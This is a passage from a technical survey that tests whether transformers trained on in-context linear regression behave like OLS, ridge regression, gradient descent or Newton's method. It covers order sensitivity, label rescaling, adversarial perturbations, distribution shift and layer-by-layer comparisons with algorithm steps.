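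Transformers of the kind Garg and colleagues used are not built to ignore the order of the examples, because each position receives information only from earlier positions. They can learn to nearly ignore it. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* tested such a model on logistic regression, a classification task, with 20 examples. Across ten orderings for each of 60 test cases, the predictions hardly changed and stayed close to the best possible ones.

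*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a larger effect in experiments on text classification or linear regression. The standard deviation of the loss across orderings was about 11% of the mean loss. The paper treats this as minor, which is reasonable for estimating which examples matter. But OLS would have a standard deviation of exactly zero, though a model with a small average loss could vary by 11% and still be very close to OLS.

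Measuring the predictions themselves makes this precise. For a fixed context and query, let V be the variance of the model's predictions across orderings. Then, for any algorithm that ignores order,

average squared difference = (mean prediction − algorithm's prediction)² + V.

The variance V is therefore a lower limit on the model's average squared difference from any order-independent algorithm. The online method predicts 0.75 or 1, so V is 0.016.

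A model that ignored its context would have a V of zero, so a small V does not imply agreement with the algorithm. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) therefore reports order sensitivity alongside predictive accuracy.

Designers can also build the symmetry into a network. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* omits positional information because the regression problem does not depend on order. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) replaced an order-independent model with a plain transformer that reads the context as a sequence, and the plain transformer did substantially worse on random smooth functions.

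### Rescaling the labels

Unlike OLS, fixed ridge and GD from zero, Liu and colleagues' transformer did not scale its predictions in proportion to the labels. Naim, Bolte and Asher studied this failure in more detail in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free polynomials of one variable. For straight lines a + bx, they drew a, b and x uniformly between −1 and 1 for training, then tested the model with a and b drawn between −σ and σ, which has the same effect as multiplying the labels by σ.

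The experiment compared the standard transformer with several variants. One had no final normalisation, the step that rescales the last internal vector before the network computes its prediction. Another, the set regressor, averaged learned summaries of the examples instead of using attention, so their order could not affect its predictions. In the hybrid, a transformer turned the inputs into 17 features without receiving any labels, and an exact ridge regression step with λ = 0.001 then fitted the labels to those features. The table gives the mean squared errors.

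| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Hybrid with built-in ridge | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For a rule that is linear in the labels, the squared error should grow a hundredfold between σ = 1 and σ = 10. The hybrid's error grew by a factor of about 110, while the standard transformer's grew by a factor of three million. The set regressor's error at σ = 10 was close to 44, the error from always predicting 0. The set regressor has exact order symmetry, so that symmetry does not guarantee the right response to scale.

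The hybrid passes because its designers built in the linear fit, so its success is not evidence that transformers learn a linear fit. At σ = 1, its error was almost 80 times that of the standard transformer. Naim and colleagues point out that such a design requires knowing the right fitting method in advance.

They also multiplied all labels of the same contexts by a constant α and computed the ratio

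r(α) = average |prediction after scaling| / (α · average |prediction before scaling|).

The ratio stayed near 1 for least squares and kernel ridge regression (ridge on a nonlinear transformation of the inputs), but fell well below 1 for the transformers with and without final normalisation because their predictions grew too slowly. The ratio ignores signs and averages over contexts, so a value of 1 would not guarantee the right response in every context. A stricter test would check, for each context, whether the prediction after scaling equals α times the original prediction.

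Final normalisation explains part of the failure. It keeps the last internal vector within a fixed range, and Naim and colleagues proved that the predictions then have a fixed upper limit, whatever the context. OLS has no such limit, because multiplying the labels by α also multiplies its predictions by α, so no transformer with final normalisation can match OLS at all label scales. But the version trained without final normalisation failed in almost the same way, so the limit cannot have been masking an otherwise correct regression rule.

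Another suspected cause of the failure is attention, which can concentrate on very few examples. When the query was far outside the training range, the first layer's attention was as concentrated as if it used only about 1.8 positions. Flattening the attention did not restore accuracy, either in a trained model or in a new one trained with flatter attention, so the concentration alone does not explain the failure.

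The training range clearly affected the model's error. A model trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at σ = 5, compared with 4.29 for the original model. At σ = 10 its error was 1.61. OLS errors should not depend on a training range, so this is good evidence that the model learned an approximation for the label sizes seen in training.

Another remedy is to divide each context's labels by their own scale and multiply the prediction back, which makes the scale symmetry exact. Naim and colleagues found that this helped with very large labels but raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.10. Tabular software that standardises labels adds a similar symmetry outside the network, so testing the whole package for it can't show anything about the network's own rule.

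Setting α to −1 reverses the sign of every label, and the prediction should reverse its sign too. This is a fairer test for models trained on symmetric distributions, because the new context is as likely as the original and a failure could not be due to unfamiliar labels. Rotating all the inputs and the query together has the same advantage when inputs and weights are standard normal, and it should leave the predictions of OLS, ridge and GD unchanged.

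### Changes chosen to mislead

Random changes may miss a model's weaknesses, so Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, 2024) searched for harmful ones. They chose a wrong answer in advance and changed a few examples to force the model to give it. If two predictors run the same algorithm, a change that forces one to give the wrong answer should force the other to give it too.

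Suppose an attack on the running dataset aims for a wrong prediction of 5. One GD step predicts half of y2, so changing y2 from 2 to 10 makes it predict 5. With the same change, OLS predicts 9 and ridge predicts 3.8. The attack makes all three predictions worse but reaches its target only for GD.

If a method is linear in the labels and its sensitivity to one label is not zero, changing that label alone can produce any desired prediction. Anwar and colleagues proved that a single layer of linear attention trained on regression has this weakness, and they note that OLS has a similar one. The necessary change can be very large. In their setting of 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the typical sensitivities given above imply that moving the prediction by the size of a typical label requires changing one label by about 6 times that size for OLS and about 14 times for one GD step.

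They then attacked transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, the type Garg and colleagues used. They adjusted selected examples step by step to bring the prediction closer to the wrong answer, limiting the number of altered examples but not the size of the changes. For an 8-layer transformer, altering one input out of 40 was enough to bring the prediction very close to the wrong answer. Attacks on labels generally had to alter several labels.

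OLS also seemed to resist attacks on a single label, but this must be due to the search, since some value of that label would produce the target prediction exactly. The search ran for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. At a typical sensitivity of 0.16, each step closes only about 0.05% of the remaining gap, so more than half of the gap would be left at the end. Because the difficulty of an attack depends partly on the search settings, comparing the predictors' outputs on the same altered context is safer.

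Anwar and colleagues computed attacks against one step of gradient descent (GD) and tested them on trained models. The attacks worked on linear attention layers, as expected from the close match von Oswald and colleagues had found between such layers and one GD step. On GPT-2-style transformers, the attacks caused large errors but did not produce the attacker's chosen answer, regardless of the number of layers. This is strong evidence that these transformers do not perform a single GD step.

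The predictions of OLS and the transformers moved further apart as the target became less plausible. Attacks that altered the inputs produced a much larger gap when they were designed for the transformer than when they were designed for OLS. The transformers seem to share some of the weaknesses of OLS and to have others of their own. Attacks that altered the labels produced this asymmetry only in the 12-layer and 16-layer models.

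Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their training seed, although they transferred well between models with three or six layers. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the large models may have learned different algorithms. The models may also all approximate OLS on familiar data and make different errors elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments cannot identify the mechanism. In either case, an attack's poor transfer from a transformer to OLS is weaker evidence against OLS if the attack also fails on a transformer that differs only in its training seed.

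Training on attacked contexts made the models more resistant. Models trained on three altered examples were also much more resistant to seven, though resistance to altered labels somewhat reduced accuracy on clean data. A method with fixed label weights can resist altered labels only by making those weights small, whereas a method that compares labels can discount one that doesn't fit the rest. These results show that a model's reaction to changed labels depends on the contexts it was trained on.

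### How large should the change be?

In general, a derivative describes only very small changes. In the example with the moving input, the OLS prediction has a derivative of 1 at δ = 0. Extrapolating linearly gives a prediction of 1.9 at δ = 0.9, but the actual prediction is 10. For label changes of any size, the derivative of OLS gives the exact change in prediction, but a transformer's derivative may not.

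The effect of a small change is also hard to measure if the model's errors vary irregularly from context to context. Garg and colleagues' transformer was typically wrong by 0.1 after 40 examples. Changing one label by 0.1 moves the OLS prediction by only about 0.016, a shift that such errors could hide. Changing it by 4.5, the size of a typical label, moves the prediction by about 0.7, but the altered label may be unlike anything in the training data.

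When the training labels are noisy, a natural size for a change to a label is about one standard deviation of the noise, because the model could have met the resulting context in training. Noise-free training gives no such guide, because once there are more examples than dimensions, changing a single label by any amount usually leaves a context that no weight vector fits. Only label changes that correspond to a new weight vector keep the context realistic, and every accurate model will follow those correctly, whatever its algorithm.

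## Does the agreement hold on data unlike the training data?

Training determines a model's behaviour only on contexts like those in the training data, but OLS is defined for any inputs and labels. Comparing their predictions on other data can therefore distinguish a model that has learned OLS from one that only matches it on data like the training data.

A small case shows how much training can leave open. After simplification, a single layer of linear attention predicts

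x_qᵀ·A·(1/n)Xᵀy,

where x_q is the query and A is a matrix of learned parameters. Suppose the second coordinate of every training input is 0. Then only the top-left entry of A affects the training loss. In the running dataset, (1/n)Xᵀy is (1.5, 1), so the layer answers the query (0, 1) with 1.5 times the bottom-left entry of A plus the bottom-right entry. Nothing in training pushes this number towards the correct answer, 1. OLS predicts 1 because its formula has no parameters left over from earlier data.

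### Kinds of shift

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In a task shift, the labels depend on the inputs differently at test time than in training, for example through unfamiliar weights or added noise. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes between training and test, for example to a new scale, covariance or subspace. In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the context inputs in the same prompt.

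The reference algorithms respond differently to covariate shifts. The table assumes clean labels and enough examples to determine the weights.

| Change in the inputs | OLS | Ridge, fixed λ | GD, fixed step size and number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Exact | Closer to OLS | Can overshoot and diverge |
| Smaller | Exact | Shrinks the weights more | Stops further from the solution |
| Less variation in some directions | Exact | Shrinks those weights more | Slower in those directions |
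| A different subspace of the same dimension | Exact | Same average error | Same average error |

Query shifts are easier to handle. Once the context determines the weights, a linear method can predict the output for any query, and Zhang and colleagues show that a trained layer of linear attention can too if the contexts are long. When the query is orthogonal to every input in the context, OLS, ridge and GD from zero all predict 0, and Garg and colleagues found that their transformer does too. Hill and colleagues suspect that one of Garg and colleagues' shift tests succeeded only because the mismatch was within the prompt.

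Garg and colleagues also tested their transformer on inputs distributed differently from the training inputs. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), it performed well on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace but less well on inputs whose variance fell steeply from one direction to the next. The first result is less surprising, since the training inputs had covered all 20 dimensions.

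### Larger and more uneven inputs

If we double the inputs of the running dataset and keep the true weights at (1, 1), the labels become 2 and 4, and the query becomes (0, 2), with a true label of 2. OLS still finds the weights (1, 1). Ridge with λ = 1 improves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.97, 0.83). One GD step with η = 1 now gives (6, 4) instead of (1.5, 1), so it predicts 8 for the query. Further steps increase the error, because each one multiplies the error in the direction of greatest variation by −4.2, compared with −0.3 at the original scale.

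Zhang and colleagues proved that a layer of linear attention has the same weakness. They trained it, in theory, by GD with infinitely small steps on noise-free tasks with N examples each and inputs with covariance matrix Λ. From a suitable starting point, the matrix A converges to the inverse of

Γ = (1 + 1/N)·Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)·I,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. The layer thus performs one GD step with a separate step size for each principal direction of the inputs, and training fixes these step sizes. If the test inputs are c times larger, its predictions are about c² times too large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer does not implement OLS, even where the two give similar predictions. It does run a definite algorithm, though. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer likewise failed on doubled inputs exactly as a GD step does.

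Training on varied inputs does not eliminate a single linear layer's error. Zhang and colleagues considered tasks in which each coordinate's variance is redrawn for each task from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For a coordinate with variance v, a step size of a recovers a fraction av of its weight, so no single a works for every context. With long contexts, the best compromise is a = 1/3, and predictions are on average a third of their correct size. By the same calculation, the mean squared error is a third of the labels' mean square.

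Deeper transformers do better than shallower ones on data unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional inputs. Models trained with a single covariance matrix also worked when the matrix varied randomly, but failed when the inputs were scaled up by a factor of two or three. Training with random covariance matrices helped, but these models still did worse than OLS at three times the scale. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a transformer partly handled inputs scaled by factors from 0.33 to 2, but not much larger ones.

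Hill and colleagues scaled the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of OLS and ridge hardly changed, but the error of a transformer trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. Training on scales 1, 2 and 3 together substantially reduced this growth. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a similar benefit from redrawing each coordinate's variance for every training sequence. Varied training therefore widens the range of input scales over which a transformer resembles OLS, as it did for label scales.

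Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2-style models made much larger errors when test contexts were longer than those in training. They suspect the cause is the learned parameters that mark each position in the context. Training never updates these parameters for positions beyond the training length, so they keep their random initial values. A model with this fault could fail on a long context whichever regression algorithm it used.

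### Inputs from an unfamiliar subspace

Hill and colleagues designed a test that does not depend on scale. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on noise-free tasks with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, but projected every input onto the same randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The regression weights still came from the full 20-dimensional normal distribution. They tested the model on inputs from the training subspace, its 10-dimensional orthogonal complement, and the whole space.

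One of their baselines was OLS on projected inputs. It removes the part of each input that lies outside the training subspace, keeps the original labels and fits what is left. A model that had learned OLS for the familiar directions and ignored the rest would behave like this. The expected squared errors after 40 examples follow from the set-up:

| Test inputs | OLS | OLS on projected inputs | Always answering 0 |
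|---|---|---|---|
| Training subspace | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Complement | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole space | 0 | 13.4 | 20 |

The transformer performed well on the training subspace, but its error rose sharply on the complement, and it failed to generalise to the whole space. Hill and colleagues also blended the two parts of each input in different proportions. The error rose gradually as the unfamiliar part grew and did not match the error of OLS on inputs projected onto the training subspace, so the transformer was not simply ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

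This rules out exact OLS as a description of the model on all inputs. It also rules out ridge with a fixed λ and ordinary GD, which treat all directions alike and would have the same average error on the complement as on the training subspace. In this respect the subspace test is more powerful than a test with larger inputs, because ordinary GD would also fail the test with larger inputs.

Large errors in unfamiliar directions do not rule out an algorithm whose constants depend on direction. Suppose Zhang and colleagues' linear layer trains with 40 examples per task on inputs that have variance 1 in ten directions and almost none in the other ten. By their formula, its step size is 0.78 in the first ten directions and about 4 in the others. If it were then tested on inputs with variance 1 in only the other ten directions, its predictions would be about four times too large, and its squared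 error would be about 13 times the labels' mean square. Yet the layer performs the same single step on every context. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, the training inputs had no variance in the unfamiliar directions, so the training loss could not determine how the model should treat them.

The fault may lie before any regression begins, in the learned linear map that the transformer uses to turn each 20-dimensional input into a 256-dimensional internal vector. The training loss did not depend on how this map handled the unfamiliar directions, so later layers may have received distorted inputs. An experimenter could check this by retraining only the input map on the whole space. If accuracy returned, the later layers would contain a more general method than the original test suggested.

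Hill and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual internal states. For each prompt, they took the vectors from which the network computes its predictions and found the directions in which these vary most. On familiar prompts, the first two directions barely changed from prompt to prompt. They used this pattern to define a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts like those in training, but only 19% of prompts from the complement. For a transformer trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%.

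Errors also tended to be larger on prompts that departed further from the pattern. If the network computes something different on the complement, its failure there is weak evidence about the method it uses on familiar data.

### The remaining error on familiar data

Hill and colleagues also found that, even on the training subspace, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude above that of OLS once there were enough examples to determine the answer. Training for two or three times as many steps made no appreciable difference.

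This is compatible with the close match Garg and colleagues reported, because a gap of this size can be too small to see on a linear axis.

A large ratio to the error of OLS also doesn't show that a model lacks a regression algorithm, because a model could run ridge regression perfectly and still fail this test. In Hill and colleagues' own comparison, ridge regression too had an error orders of magnitude larger than that of OLS. With λ = 1, 20 dimensions and 40 clean examples, ridge leaves an error of about 0.4% of the labels' mean square, several times the 0.06% of Garg and colleagues' transformer.

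Another of their experiments suggests that a transformer can apply a ridge-like rule to data unlike its training data. They trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones. Its error was similar to that of ridge and higher than that of OLS or a transformer trained on clean labels. Ridge with a λ chosen for the training noise would shrink the weights unnecessarily on clean data, so the transformer's failure to match OLS after the shift is evidence that it follows a known algorithm.

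### Unfamiliar weights

Hill and colleagues repeated the subspace experiment in reverse, with inputs that covered all 20 dimensions and training weights from a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer again did much worse on tasks whose weights came from the complement of that subspace.

The result looks the same, but here even a model that had learned the training tasks perfectly would fail. The best predictor for those tasks assumes that the weights lie in the familiar subspace, so it projects the inputs onto that subspace and then runs OLS. On weights from the complement, its expected squared error after 40 examples would be 13.4, compared with 10 for always predicting 0. The failure shows that the model isn't running OLS in 20 dimensions, but we would expect the same failure from a model that had learned its training tasks well.

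Two further findings support this reading. The model's implied weights had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. Hill and colleagues also trained models on weights from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and the error on familiar tasks levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions. OLS in 20 dimensions would need 20 examples. In the 10-dimensional case, OLS in 20 dimensions still has an expected squared error of 5 after ten examples, while OLS on projected inputs is already exact.

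In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe similar behaviour in a GPT-2 model trained on mathematical functions. When given an unfamiliar kind of function, the model acted as if it were using gradient descent to fit a familiar kind of function to the examples.

For linear attention, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, worked out exactly which new weights cause errors. In their model, each training weight vector comes from one of several subspaces. With long contexts, the trained layer handles any weight vector in the span of these subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a version of this result for contexts of finite length. If the test weights come from a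 subspace tilted by an angle θ out of the span, the expected squared error is

q·sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the dimension of the span and σ² the noise variance. At 30° without noise, the error is a quarter of the labels' mean square. At 90°, as in Hill and colleagues' test with weights from the complement, the layer does no better than always answering 0. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a 6-layer GPT-2 model, with 20 dimensions and a 10-dimensional span.

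The layer can generalise within the span because it is too simple to exploit the training distribution fully. For example, if all training weights lie along one of the two axes, as (a, 0) or (0, b), the true weights of the running dataset, (1, 1), never occur in training. If the training labels also contain a little noise, the best predictor for those training tasks estimates the running dataset's weights as about (1.5, 0), the axis vector that fits best, and predicts 0 for the query (0, 1). A linear layer has to use the same matrix A for every context, so it cannot select an axis based on the context. It recovers (1, 1) if the context is long enough.

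### How alignment between training and test tasks governs error

With shorter contexts, the layer also makes larger errors for weights that were merely rare in training. Take two dimensions, ten clean examples and standard normal inputs, and let the training weights have variance 1.8 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. The best linear layer then has step sizes of 0.83 and 0.48. A test weight of 1 in the first direction produces an expected squared error of 0.19, and one in the second produces 0.39. The total error depends on how the test weights divide their variance between the directions:

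| Variance of test weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| (1.8, 0.2), as in training | 0.42 |
| (0.2, 1.8) | 0.74 |
| (2, 0) | 0.38 |

OLS would have an error of zero in all three cases.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the general formula for the error of linear attention in high dimensions, allowing for noise and a limited number of training tasks. One part of the error depends on the total variance of the test weights. The other measures misalignment by multiplying the test variance in each direction by a factor that is larger where the training weights varied less, then summing the results.

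Unexpectedly, the formula implies that the easiest test tasks are those with all their variance in the training distribution's strongest direction, as in the last row of the table, rather than those drawn from the training distribution itself. It also implies that when training includes few distinct weight vectors, it can help to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks use. Adding training tasks can even raise the error if they are poorly aligned with the test tasks.

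Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and tested it on many weight distributions. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's errors averaged 0.99. Two simpler measures of alignment reached 0.98 and 0.96, so the high correlation does not confirm every detail of the formula. It does show that a nonlinear transformer's errors under this kind of shift can be predictable.

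### Training on part of the task space

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the task space the training data covered. They used 10 dimensions, up to 50 examples and weight vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. The training vectors came only from a cap of the sphere, within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained 12 transformers with φ from 15° to 180° and tested each on narrow bands across the whole sphere.

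With clean labels, models trained on caps below about 120° did well only on weights from their own cap. Above that angle, they did about equally well across the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all changed at the same angle.

In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the models that generalised had trained on nearly every kind of task. However, the threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap contains only 75% of the surface. The share of the surface alone therefore does not determine the threshold.

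Even the narrowest cap spans the whole space, so Kwon and colleagues' result implies that a linear layer trained on such a cap should handle every weight vector if the contexts are long enough. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did not. Deeper networks can therefore fail even when the test weights lie in the span of the training weights.

With few examples, the narrow-cap models were more accurate than OLS on tasks from their own cap, because they could use what they had learned about the likely weights. Above 120°, the models performed much like OLS, except that their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten examples.

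The number of training tasks also affects generalisation. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, each on between 4 and 2,048 weight vectors. Models trained on too few vectors failed on new tasks, even tasks from the training cap. Models trained on many vectors from a narrow cap generalised within that cap, and only those trained on many vectors from a wide cap generalised to the whole sphere. When they restricted the inputs to a cap instead of the weights, they saw a less regular change at about 105°.

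They suggest that Hill and colleagues' models failed because the test weights were orthogonal to all the training weights, and so had zero dot-product similarity to them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the wide-cap models succeeded on weights pointing almost directly away from the centre of their cap. But those models had trained on a wide range of other directions, while Hill and colleagues' models had never trained on weights with any component in the complement.

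Goddard and colleagues' results also provide evidence for OLS that a match on familiar tasks cannot, because a low training loss is enough to explain close agreement with the best predictor on those tasks. The best predictor for a 120° cap can only use weights from that cap. For a true weight vector 175° from the centre, the nearest weights in the cap give a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. The transformers' error was much lower and close to the zero error of OLS, even though the training loss did not reward agreement with OLS on these tasks.

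## Do the model's layers follow the algorithm's steps?

A model that agreed with OLS on every dataset could still compute its answers in several ways. GD and Newton's iteration both converge to OLS, so final predictions cannot distinguish them, but they produce different weights at intermediate steps. Researchers therefore read a prediction from each of the transformer's layers and check whether the predictions change from layer to layer as an algorithm's do from step to step.

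### Matching layers to steps

A transformer's output layer turns the last layer's internal vector into a prediction. The earlier layers have no output layer, so Fu and colleagues trained one for each, leaving all other parameters unchanged. Each new output layer is a linear function of the internal vector at the query's position. For each layer of the transformer, they then looked for the number of steps at which an algorithm was most similar to that layer, measured by similarity of errors (SimE) or of induced weights (SimW). They call this the best-matching number of steps.

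A match at a single layer cannot identify the algorithm. On the running dataset, Newton's iteration with α = 0.2 has the weights (1.026, 0.958) after six updates, and GD with η = 1 has (1.025, 0.959) after nine steps. The difference lies in how much work further progress takes:

| Newton updates | Share of the slowest-shrinking error that remains | GD steps for the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 4 to 5 |
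| 6 | 15% | 9 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 18 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 36 |

Each additional Newton update doubles the matching number of GD steps, so if a model's successive layers match 5, 6, 7 and 8 Newton updates, the number of GD steps they match must grow exponentially. Fu and colleagues take a steady rise in an algorithm's matching steps from layer to layer as evidence that the model and the algorithm converge at the same rate.

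### About three Newton iterations per layer

Fu and colleagues trained their main model, which had 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, on noise-free tasks with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. Its error fell from layer to layer, and with more examples than dimensions it fell at an accelerating rate between layers 3 and 8, as it does for Newton's method. The table gives the step counts that matched best by SimE, with scores in brackets. For GD, Fu and colleagues show only every fiftieth step.

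| Layer | Newton's method | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | up to 50 |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 2 (0.923) | up to 50 |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | up to 50 |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | about 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 15 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 8 | about 17 (0.988) | about 29 (0.990) | 400 to 1,000 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | about 38 (0.994) | 900 or more (0.986) |

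From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer adds about three Newton iterations. After that, the number of iterations stays near 21 because both the model and the algorithm are close to OLS. The number of GD steps grows so fast that a single layer would have to perform hundreds of them.

This argument depends on the step counts, because conjugate gradient, the faster relative of GD, scores at least as high as Newton's method at every layer in the table. Fu and colleagues consider conjugate gradient too slow because the number of steps that best matches each layer roughly doubles from one layer to the next. That reasoning assumes that all layers do about the same amount of work. Later layers could do more, since layers have different parameters, but this would hardly explain hundreds of GD steps in one layer.

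BFGS, which builds up an estimate of S⁻¹ from successive gradients, shows a steady trend like Newton's method, rising linearly from layer 6 to layer 11. Limited-memory BFGS falls behind. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss, here S, to correct its steps.

A high SimE can be misleading, as it is in the first two layers. Their SimE with the first Newton iteration is 0.920, although their SimW with it is almost exactly zero. These layers have not yet learned anything from the context, so they predict values close to zero and their errors are about as large as the labels themselves. An algorithm that has barely started makes similar errors for the same reason.

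Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations. With 12 layers, this construction allows only four iterations, while the trained model reaches the equivalent of about 20. The trained model must therefore work differently, even if it converges at a similar rate. The figure of three iterations per layer is also partly due to the slow start of Newton's method. While M is very small, the update 2M − M·S·M only about doubles it, so a method with a better starting value would reach the same point in fewer iterations.

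The pattern is fairly robust. Fu and colleagues found the same accelerating convergence in a 24-layer model and when the labels had noise of standard deviation 0.1. In a 12-layer model with one attention head per layer, progress started later, but the best-matching number of Newton iterations then rose from 3 at layer 5 to about 17 at layer 10.

### Inputs that vary unevenly

Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others slow GD far more than Newton's method, so they make a harder test. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on inputs whose largest variance was 100 times the smallest (a condition number of 100). They chose new random directions for each sequence, so the model couldn't learn one fixed correction for all sequences.

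GD now needed about 2,000 steps to converge, and about 600 just to match layer 6. The transformer still came close to the OLS solution within its 12 layers. This is strong evidence that the transformer does not implement plain GD, regardless of the similarity scores.

This result is weaker evidence for Newton's method. The last layers again matched about 21 iterations, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the method's mild dependence on the condition number. But an iteration that starts from αS should need roughly a dozen more updates to converge in the weakest directions. Incomplete convergence there would hardly affect SimE, because these directions contribute only about 1% of the labels' mean square.

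On these inputs, the final layer's implied weights do differ noticeably from those of both Newton's method and GD. The layer's best SimW with Newton's method fell from 0.974 to 0.935, and its SimW with GD after 3,000 steps was 0.933. A cosine of 0.935 leaves a squared error of about 13% even after the best rescaling, compared with 5% at 0.974.

### Gradient descent with second-order speed

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, offer another explanation for the fast convergence. They analysed GD++, the variant of GD that von Oswald and colleagues had found in deeper networks with linear attention. Besides taking a GD step, each GD++ layer transforms the inputs:

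x_new = (I − γS)x, where S is computed from the current inputs.

This transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. In the running dataset, the eigenvalues of S are 2.62 and 0.38. After one transformation with γ = 0.2, they are 0.59 and 0.33. Their ratio falls from 6.9 to 1.8, which makes the problem much easier for the next GD step.

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, GD++ reaches an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. Newton's method has the same rate. A network could therefore show the pattern Fu and colleagues reported without computing an explicit inverse.

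Whether this result is an objection to Fu and colleagues' conclusion depends on what counts as gradient descent. They cite it as support, since GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse and is itself a second-order method. Both groups agree that plain GD is too slow. It remains unclear how the network uses S, and we cannot determine that from a convergence rate.

Linear-attention networks provide more direct evidence for GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained networks of two and five layers with the same number of steps of GD and GD++, tuning the settings of both methods. The networks outperformed GD and agreed much more closely with GD++, including on tasks at other scales. Fu and colleagues' model used softmax attention, so this finding may not apply to it.

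Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, trained separate linear-attention models with one to six layers rather than examining the intermediate layers of one model. The inputs were 10-dimensional, with 50 examples. They varied one coordinate of a query, held the others fixed, and plotted each model's predictions beside those of Newton's method run for as many iterations as the model had layers. They used both the standard iteration, which squares the remaining fraction of the error, and a third-order version, which cubes it.

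The models' predictions lay between those of the standard iteration and its third-order version. Giannou and colleagues explain this by counting matrix powers. One layer of linear attention can produce up to the third power of a matrix, and two layers up to the ninth. The standard iteration reaches the third power after one update and the seventh after two, while the third-order version reaches the fifth and the seventeenth. By this count, three standard updates per layer would be too many for linear attention. The limit does not apply to Fu and colleagues' model, because softmax attention doesn't produce polynomials.

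The models did not follow the linear function for query values outside the range seen in training, so their match with Newton's iteration is limited to inputs within that range. Models with more than four layers were hardly better than four-layer models, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

A shallow model may also solve the problem differently from the first layers of a deep one, since training optimises the shallow model's final answer. Akyürek and colleagues trained models of different depths on clean labels and found that those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, while those with eight or more matched OLS. The shallow models could still be running the same kind of method as the deep ones for fewer steps, because stopping an iterative method early shrinks the weights in weakly determined directions, much as ridge does.

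### Kernel ridge regression, layer by layer

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, extended the layer-by-layer comparison to curved functions. Their reference, Gaussian kernel ridge regression, measures the similarity of two inputs by

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2v²)),

which falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. It gives every example a coefficient by solving (K + λI)c = y, where K is the matrix of similarities between the examples. The prediction is the sum of the coefficients, each multiplied by its example's similarity to the query. On the running dataset with v = 1 and λ = 1, the coefficients are 0.22 and 0.93, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.65.

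They trained 12-layer transformers on random smooth functions of 5-dimensional inputs, with up to 40 examples and label noise of standard deviation 0.05. For these tasks, kernel ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance is Bayes-optimal. They trained an output layer for each layer, as Fu and colleagues had done. They found the implied coefficients by fitting a combination of the example similarities to the model's answers on 200 queries.

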